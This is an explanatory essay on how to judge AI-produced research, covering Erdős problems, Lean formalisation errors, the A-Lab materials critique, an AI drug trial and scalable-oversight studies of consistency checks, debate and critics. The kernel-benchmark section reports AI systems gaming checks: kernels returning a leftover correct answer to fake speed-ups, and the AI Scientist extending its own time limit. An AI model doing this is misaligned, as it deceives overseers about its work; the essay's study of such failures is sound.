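These results are useful, but finding a solution in an old paper is different from discovering one, and a count of "open problems solved" can easily mix the two. *From Solvers to Research* describes one large effort in which AI work on 700 Erdős problems settled 13, eight of which already had a solution in the literature.

An AI system can also write its own proof of a result that someone has already proved. GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems in January 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of them, number 397, was a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. That doesn't make the proof wrong, but it means experts had never been stuck on the problem, and the proof had seemed impressive because people thought they had been.

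The verdict on Problem 728 has held up better. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes 728 as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution found. The problem was minor, and the proof used known methods.

The reliability of the verdict "no earlier solution found" depends on how well people searched. Suppose half of the problems an AI system solves already have a published solution, and a search finds it 80% of the time. When the search finds nothing, there is still a 17% chance that a published solution exists (0.1/0.6).

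A much bigger result came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. He had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane grows only slightly faster than *n*. Mathematicians had wanted this problem solved, so they are far less likely to have overlooked an earlier solution than they would be with an obscure problem. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey that includes this result among many others, treats its list as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of problems solved.

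An AI system can also go wrong by proving an easier statement than the one intended. In First Proof's second batch, UCLA's system answered problem 4 by proving a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. The problem's wording can also be at fault. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI, rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture for this reason. The conjecture says that certain mathematical theories have either countably many countable models or as many as there are real numbers. In the rejected wording, assuming the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between those two, settles the question immediately without revealing anything about the models. The collection also dropped one problem because the answer was already in the literature, and another after an audit contradicted the preprint that had supposedly solved it.

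### What a proof assistant settles

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, theorem and proof in that language, and a small central program checks that each step obeys the rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, readers can know that the stated theorem is true without following the argument. Persuasive writing, which helps wrong answers get past human judges, does not affect the result.

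People who rely on proof-checking software need to know what it has accepted. Lean lets users mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and a file with such gaps can still compile. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a project can compile while its main theorem depends, through a chain of other results, on a step that nobody has proved. Software can trace those chains automatically, but checking that the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant is harder.

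The Komlós conjecture, which mathematicians proved recently, concerns lists of vectors (arrows) of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions. It says that there is a single number *K*, the same for all lists, such that reversing some, all or none of the vectors can keep every coordinate of their sum between −*K* and *K*. The table gives three invented examples of formal versions that misstate the conjecture.

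| Mistake | What the formal version would say | Why this is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order of "for every" and "there is" | Every list has some *K* of its own | A finite list can't have an infinite sum, so a big enough *K* always exists |
| Extra assumption | One *K* works for all lists in up to 100 dimensions | Older bounds, which grow with the dimension, already give this |
| Weaker conclusion | At least one coordinate of the sum stays between −*K* and *K* | The other coordinates could be as large as they like |

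Lean, a proof checker, would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for translating research papers into Lean, calls this the most expensive failure in such work. The system therefore compares the original statement, the written plan and the Lean version before it starts on the proof.

An unexpectedly easy proof can reveal a mistake in how a theorem was formalised. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used an AI system to audit Lean statements of theorems from this leading journal. The system was instructed to look for subtle errors in the statements and to treat a simple proof or disproof as a sign that the formal version was wrong.

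Much of the work that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, 722 papers on 372 open problems, had not yet been checked in this way. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed for the collection as a whole that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal for research mathematics.

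Some statements take much more effort to compare than others. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Its Lean statement uses the standard library's definition of the function and is nine lines long, which a specialist can read carefully in a few minutes. This makes the result easier to trust than those of many shorter papers.

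The release also gave the total number of problems OpenAI had tried, which is usually missing from reports of famous successes. The model fully solved roughly 234 of about 4,000 problems, or about 6%.

### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). *推荐一个全新的Benchmark* (刘, 2026) reports that the solution came with a Lean proof.

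On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) describes this proof and a similar one for the related Euler equations. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

All of these theorems are true, but they prove different things, and a person has to decide which one answers a given question. The official wording of the prize problem allows an outside force, so the September theorem answers it. Someone who wants to know whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force needs the November theorem.

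The proofs have also led to a dispute about credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Lean can't help resolve this, because a formal proof doesn't record where its ideas came from. Dated drafts, messages and training records would be better evidence.

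Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medalists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to treating the solutions as the goal, because mathematicians solve problems to understand something. A formal proof can be a poor way to reach that understanding. The proof of Erdős problem 728 at first existed only in Lean, which gave confidence that it was correct but made it hard to digest. A mathematician then wrote an ordinary version with a lot of help from ChatGPT and checked it by hand.

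Understanding a result may also take several more proofs of it. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts that the first proof used heavy technical machinery and gave a *K* of about 7.5. A further AI-assisted proof lowered this to about 6.9. Afonso Bandeira then simplified the argument, since much of the machinery was needed only to get the smallest possible *K*, and Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary proof. The first proof had already established the conjecture, but the later ones made it much easier to see why it is true.

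## Case reports from laboratory science and engineering

To find out whether a proposed crystal or drug works, someone has to make it and measure it, which can take years. As a result, much of the evidence about AI in laboratories and engineering consists of single cases.

A case report can show that something happened, but not how often it happens. One well-checked success refutes the claim that AI systems never find anything useful in a field, and one well-documented failure can reveal an error that nobody had been looking for. But a single success could come from a system that is right half the time or from one that was right once in 10,000 attempts, and the cases that become famous are not a random sample.

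### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic compounds. Software chooses a recipe, robots mix and heat the powders, and an instrument records how the product scatters X-rays. Crystals scatter X-rays in characteristic patterns of peaks, so a program can decide whether the synthesis worked by comparing the measured pattern with the one calculated for the target compound. If the synthesis did not work, the program changes the recipe.

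The team picked its targets from the Materials Project, a database of known and calculated crystals. It chose compounds labelled "theoretical", meaning that they were missing from the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. According to Chemistry World's summary of the claim, the A-Lab produced 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

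A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The A-Lab team had classed 36 compounds as full successes, two of them made with human help. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36:

- the model fitted the X-ray data too badly to identify the product (18 compounds);
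- the team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted (8);
- the predicted structure was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing showed that the product was ordered (24);
- the compound was already in the catalogue (3).

The third error arises because a calculated crystal structure gives each element its own positions in a repeating pattern, while in real crystals similar elements often share the same positions at random. The result may be a mixture that chemists have known for decades.

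One of the A-Lab's claimed successes was Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. The predicted ordered crystal would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern lacked that peak. The width of the crystal's repeating unit also pointed to a random mixture. The unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In the A-Lab's product it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, as expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium oxide and one part nickel oxide.

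The ordered and disordered versions of a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen have almost identical X-ray patterns, so the A-Lab could not have determined from its data which one it had made. The disordered version is related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues trace many of these errors to looking only for confirmation. The A-Lab team checked whether the target could explain each pattern, but did not adequately check whether known materials could explain it equally well. If a known material would fit too, a good fit to the target is weak evidence that the target was made.

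The critique has limits. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published charts, and they don't claim their own fits are definitive. Where X-rays can't distinguish an ordered version of a material from a disordered one, the lack of evidence for order doesn't prove disorder. But a claim of a new material needs positive evidence, and in those cases there was none.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he conceded that a human could analyse the X-ray data better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

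In the 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that by "novel" they had meant only that the materials were new to the prediction platform, and that other scientists might already have known of them. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After reanalysing the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, bringing the total to 36 of 57. Reviewers checked this reanalysis, but the original team had done it. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

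The corrected total still depends on what counts as a success. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that it includes partly disordered versions of the targets. The A-Lab therefore made roughly what it was aiming for in 36 of 57 cases, but may not have made anything new. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise treats the A-Lab's record as support for automated synthesis and narrows the novelty claim in line with the correction.

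In a stricter test, Di Gianluca and colleagues also tried to make 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly stable, by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 passed (9%). Ten formed a disordered relative of the predicted structure, and eleven separated into mixtures of other materials.

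Three of the other compounds were already known, which the team discovered only when it searched the literature more thoroughly. One had been in the catalogue of known crystals all along, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical". The A-Lab team had relied on that label when choosing its targets.

Because the team reported every attempt, the 9% is a success rate for these 34 predictions and this method, but it does not apply to materials predictions in general. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that succeeded with 15 of 16 predictions in a well-understood chemical family, and another that failed with all 15 of its sulfides and selenides. A compound that doesn't form in an electric arc may still form by another method.

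### A hypothesis that matched unpublished work

In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested it with a question whose answer his team had found but not yet published.

Penadés's team wanted to know how closely related segments of DNA had got into many different species of bacteria. These segments live in bacteria and spread by using viruses. Each segment can make its own protein shell, but to enter another cell the shell needs a tail from a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. The team's experiments had shown that the shells can attach to tails from different bacteriophages. The tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter, so a shell with a different tail can carry it into a new species.

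Within two days the co-scientist returned several hypotheses, and its top-ranked one matched the team's finding. Penadés told the BBC he was so astonished that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to the team's computer. Google said it did not. News reports said AI had solved in two days a problem that had taken scientists years.

The team's experiments, done without AI, had independently supported the hypothesis before the co-scientist proposed it. It was harder to tell how much the system had worked out for itself. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the team had published a paper in 2023 on how these segments take tails from bacteriophages, and that the system had received this paper. Penadés told the magazine that the system had put together pieces that had all been published separately.

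The 2023 paper did not contain the whole answer. At the time, the researchers thought a shell could only take a tail from a virus infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails outside the cell. The co-scientist may have identified a reason to doubt the supposed restriction, or it may have overlooked the restriction. If it overlooked the restriction, it was right partly because it missed something the experts believed. Nobody can tell from the answer alone which happened.

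The verdict that the hypothesis was correct has held up, but the claim that the system reproduced years of work in two days has held up less well. Much of the team's time had gone into experiments, which the co-scientist did not do. It also started from a well-chosen question and from papers the team had helped write.

A fairer test would be to run the same system several times with and without the 2023 paper, and ask experts who don't know the answer to rank the hypotheses. If the correct hypothesis ranked first only when the paper was available, the system would deserve credit mainly for combining published findings. That can still be valuable, since experts had read the same paper and drawn a narrower conclusion.

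Matches like this may become common. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which an AI system and human researchers also arrived at similar hypotheses. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, speculated that both had drawn on the same existing knowledge. As with the Erdős problems, a judge has to search the literature before calling such a result new.

### A drug for scarred lungs

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lungs become steadily more scarred for unknown reasons. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to search biological data for a way to treat the disease. The software proposed blocking an enzyme called TNIK, which was not an established target for this disease, and another AI system helped design a molecule, now called rentosertib, to do so.

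The company, Insilico, gave the first verdict on the drug's effect in patients. In November 2024 it announced that, after 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air after a deep breath than at the start, while patients on a placebo could breathe out 62.3 ml less. The full results, published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, showed the same improvement for the drug but a decline of only 20.3 ml for the placebo, which reduced the difference between the groups from 161 ml to 119 ml.

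The trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or the placebo, with 17 or 18 in each group. Its main purpose was to test safety. At least one adverse event occurred in 72% of patients on the lowest dose, 83% in each of the other two drug groups, and 71% on the placebo.

The result for breathing is encouraging but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the average change was 10.9 to 185.9 ml on the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 ml on the placebo. Treating the groups as independent gives an interval of roughly −10 to 250 ml for the difference between them. The results are therefore compatible with a large benefit and, barely, with none. The highest dose also had the best result of the three doses, so the winner's curse may have somewhat exaggerated its effect.

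A longer trial with hundreds of patients would be a much better check on whether rentosertib slows the disease. Even a clear success would not show that AI chooses drugs better than chemists. To test that, researchers would need to compare how often AI-chosen and chemist-chosen drugs succeed, counting the candidates that companies abandoned before any trial.

### The hundredfold speed-up

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels. Kernels are small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The company reported that the system's kernels performed common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as standard software. A speed-up of this size would have been surprising because engineers had already spent years optimising many of these operations.

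Other programmers ran the kernels and soon found that one with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version.

The fault was in the test, which ran the standard program, then the new kernel, and compared their answers. Some kernels skipped part of the calculation and returned a block of memory that still held the standard program's correct answer. The test therefore marked the answer correct and recorded a very short running time.

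Sakana acknowledged within days that its system had found a way to "cheat". The company tightened the test, apologised and said it would revise its paper. The original claim of 10 to 100 times speedups did not hold up, although some of the kernels may still have been useful. Later that year its researchers published a stricter benchmark for such programs.

An earlier Sakana system, the AI Scientist, also changed the conditions of its own experiments. Dharna and colleagues describe how it hit a two-hour time limit and edited the code to extend the limit to four hours. The experiment would have seemed like a success to a judge who checked only whether it finished in time.

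People should check the measuring procedure first when a score is extreme, because real improvements usually become rarer as they get larger, while a faulty test can produce a huge score as easily as a small one. In an invented example, 10% of a system's programs really run twice as fast as the standard version and 0.01% really run 100 times as fast. Another 1% exploit a fault in the test, which makes a tenth of them appear twice as fast and half of them appear 100 times as fast.

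| Measured speed-up | Programs with a real speed-up | Programs that exploit the fault | Chance that the speed-up is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 100 times | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% |

The same test is very reliable for modest scores and almost worthless for extreme ones.

Systems that search for high scores make this worse. They try many programs, keep those that score best and build on them, so they will tend to keep a program that exploits a fault in the test. A second measurement can correct for the winner's curse, but it won't help if the test still has the fault.

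A better check changes the part of the procedure that might be at fault. Programmers can clear the memory before each run, use new inputs and measure the time with a different tool. They can also compare the result with physical limits. A chip that can read 3 terabytes per second from its main memory needs at least 0.1 milliseconds to read 300 megabytes. If a kernel has to read that much data from main memory and appears to finish in 0.01 milliseconds, either the timing is wrong or the kernel has not done the work.

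None of this means judges should reject every extreme result. Krenn was right to look for a bug when Melvin found ten dimensions instead of nine, even though there was none.

### Research ideas before and after testing

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well verdicts on untested ideas predict the results of trying them, which single cases can't show. It used 43 research ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts. In an earlier study, experts had rated the AI system's ideas as more novel and, on average, more exciting and more likely to work.

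Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea on a topic they had chosen, without revealing whether it came from a person or AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

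| | Human ideas: before → after | AI ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, but lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, with a difference of 1.8 points for effectiveness.

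The evidence that the earlier ratings had overestimated the AI ideas relative to the human ones is stronger than the evidence that the human ideas were better. When each idea was counted once, none of the differences after testing was statistically significant. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on four of the five main measures (all except soundness), but reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence.

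The reviewers' comments suggest why. Many reviewers who rated untested ideas assumed they would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished work could check whether the ideas improved results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the earlier reviewers had overlooked.

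Six of the AI ideas also called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left these six out, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas. The winner's curse doesn't explain the result well either, since the researchers were assigned ideas at random, not because the ideas had scored highly.

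Poorer execution could explain some of the drop. The people who carried out AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for human ideas. However, reviewers gave the two groups equal scores for code quality and nearly equal scores for faithfulness to the original idea.

The ratings before testing also poorly predicted the later ratings of individual ideas. The correlation was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas. A laboratory that chose the AI ideas rated most exciting from this set would probably have done no better than one that chose at random.

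The comparison applies elsewhere only to a limited extent. The ideas covered one narrow kind of research, and the AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that newer ones have far surpassed. The final scores were also expert opinions about short papers, not measures of lasting scientific value. Still, the comparison is much more informative than a few chosen successes. Si and colleagues note that earlier work, including the paper on Google's co-scientist, had tested only one or two AI ideas by experiment.

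### More hypotheses than experiments

If ratings predict results this badly, scientists need to test more ideas. But AI reduces the effort of generating ideas much faster than the effort of running experiments. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as doing experiments or collecting data.

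AI also creates work, because its outputs need checking. The scientists saved an average of nearly seven hours a week by using AI. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs. For 46%, it was more than a quarter, which is over an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours.

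The survey can't show how much of the backlog is due to AI. Funding cuts or staff shortages could also increase backlogs, and the survey had no comparison group of scientists without AI. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell or develop AI, helped run the study.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes experimental validation as still expensive and time-consuming. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a discussion with ten of its researchers and engineers, the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

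A growing backlog is good news if the hypotheses are good, but the survey did not measure their quality. In Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu says that many of the hypotheses seem worth considering. That is a verdict on untested ideas, and such verdicts proved unreliable in the study by Si and colleagues. Codreanu is also hopeful that AI can help choose which experiments to run by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value.

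If laboratories test only the ideas with the highest scores, however, they can't find out how many good ideas the scoring rejected. They could also test a few of the rejected ideas, chosen at random. A laboratory that can run 100 experiments, for instance, might use 90 for the highest-scoring ideas and 10 for a random sample of the rest. If three of the 10 worked, the scoring would be rejecting many good ideas. If none did, the true success rate among the rejected ideas could still be as high as about 26%, so the laboratory would need to pool results from several rounds before trusting the rejections.

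## Tests of ways to judge outputs that exceed the judge's own ability

Laboratories can test a proposal if there is enough time and the result will be visible, but sometimes neither condition holds. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to train its successor and predicts that the method will make the successor honest. The developer has to accept or reject the proposal, even though no available expert could have devised the method and a failure might appear only after millions of people are using the new model.

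Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. They usually study it by giving judges questions that are too hard for them but whose answers the researchers know.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in the 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating work is easier than generating it. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend.) If Leike is right, people can supervise systems more capable than they are. In arithmetic, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 works is quick. Proof assistants similarly let mathematicians check proofs of theorems they could not have proved themselves.

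Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, object that much alignment research has no such check. They argue that automating it could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases", meaning arguments that convince researchers a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI agent deliberately sabotages the work. When a task is hard to supervise, some systematic errors will go unnoticed, and the forum version of the paper adds that many studies may contain the same errors. AI agents share training data and methods, and human reviewers share biases, so twenty studies that agree may be little better evidence than one.

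The two views fit different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Dividing 8,051 by a proposed factor immediately shows whether the factor is wrong. But there is no agreed test for the claim that a training method makes models honest, and a model that passes every test today may behave differently next year. When people can't check an output directly, they can also examine the process that produced it. Carlsmith discusses both approaches in *Can we safely automate alignment research* and expects automated research to help improve them.

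### Consistency checks

Judges who can't tell whether an answer is right can sometimes tell that two answers can't both be right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method. They look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, and check whether the model's answers are related in the same way.

Chess has many such relations. If White and Black exchange positions and the board is mirrored to match, the player to move has the same prospects as before. Suppose an engine scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win) and gives 0.6 to a position but 0.1 to its mirror image. Both positions have the same true value, so at least one score is off by 0.25 or more, though the check doesn't show which one.

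Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| What should leave the score unchanged | Positions | By more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
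| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, occurring in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero because the move let White force checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

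None of these percentages is an error rate. An engine that misjudges a position and its mirror image in the same way passes the check, and a useless program that scored every position 0 would pass all four.

The probabilities a forecaster gives to an event and its opposite must also add up to 100%. If a forecaster gives them 50% and 70%, the total is 20 points too high, so at least one figure is off by 10 points or more. But a forecaster can pass this check by giving 50% to everything, or by giving 1% to an almost certain event and 99% to its opposite.

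Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models about future events. They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. The table shows how often the answers broke each rule by more than 0.2 on the researchers' scale.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
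| Running totals never fall and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The rows are not comparable with each other. For the first two rules, 0.2 means a discrepancy of 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the discrepancy, so a discrepancy of just over 4 percentage points was enough to count.

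The last column shows a more serious problem. The instruction nearly eliminated failures of the rule it targeted, but the model did no better on the other rules and may have done slightly worse. Training a model to pass a particular check can therefore destroy the check's value as evidence, because the model may learn to pass it without becoming more accurate.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

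Passing a consistency check could still be evidence of accuracy, though not proof. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes they knew but which the models could not have seen in training. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting it. If a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bettor can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

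More consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy exceeded 0.9 for some rules, such as the one for conditional probabilities, but consistency on other rules predicted little about accuracy. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50% every time, because including them would have made the relationship look stronger.

They then built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts until the bettor's profit disappeared. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program used, but not on other rules. They also did not become more accurate, even though consistency was a good sign of a good forecaster. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a more recent method that examines the model's reasoning before reconciling its forecasts, and this improved both consistency and accuracy.

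A correlation across forecasters helps someone choose which model to consult, but a person with a single surprising forecast needs to know whether that forecast is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) comes closer to answering this because it found that incoherence tied to particular questions was a sign of error on those questions. The seven leading models it tested differed about 4.5-fold in coherence.

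Most of the newer models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simple checks, but harder checks still reveal faults. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which used stock-market forecasts, found more incoherence where many forecasts were logically connected, even in models that were coherent on simpler tasks. Its results also varied strongly with how the researchers asked for the forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several ways of training models to be more coherent, which may make future models' errors harder to detect without making the models correct.

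### Debates between models

A judge may do better with help from a second system that is rewarded for finding faults. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on ten scientific and technical topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, and recruited 507 non-experts as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for a statement the researchers had assigned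 to it. The table gives the share of judges who picked the true statement.

| Judge | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Individual people | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

Chance alone would produce a gain as large as that of the individual people only about 3% of the time. But the judges in the debate group started out worse than a coin toss, so they had more room to improve than the adviser group. Comparing only the final answers gives weaker evidence. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being correct after a debate and 39 of 80 after talking to an adviser. A gap of that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

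The researchers also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 51% to 58%. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Even in their best result in the table, people got about a third of the verdicts wrong. People did better in an earlier study of debates on disputed factual claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where 70.1% of their judgements were correct. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about Covid-19 reached 78.5%. The questions differed, so these figures don't show that one version of debate is better than another.

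Carro and colleagues also review the older experiments, whose results were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When the judge could see the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the gains may therefore have come from debaters giving the judge facts, which is useful but does not show that a judge can follow an argument beyond their own ability.

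### Critics for weaker judges

A critic's objection carries more information than a debater's because a critic can agree with an answer it thinks is right, while a debater has to defend its assigned side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model answer programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The same model then acted as its own critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Automatic tests and the puzzles' official solutions showed which answers were correct.

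The table compares the judge's scores when there was a critic with its scores when only the model that gave the answer argued for it. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Answering model and critic | Judge | Solved by the answering model | Solved by the judge alone | Change in the judge's score |
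|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings. (With simpler instructions, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.) In those three, the judges' false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. If 30% of outputs are right and a judge accepts 90% of those, cutting the false acceptance rate from 40% to 31% raises the share of accepted outputs that are right from 49% to 55%.

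Where the critic failed to help, it was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked the answer much less often once they had a critic's opinion, which they treated as evidence. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge verifies its claims. They acknowledge that five pairings can't establish this as a general rule, and they tested it only on questions with checkable answers.

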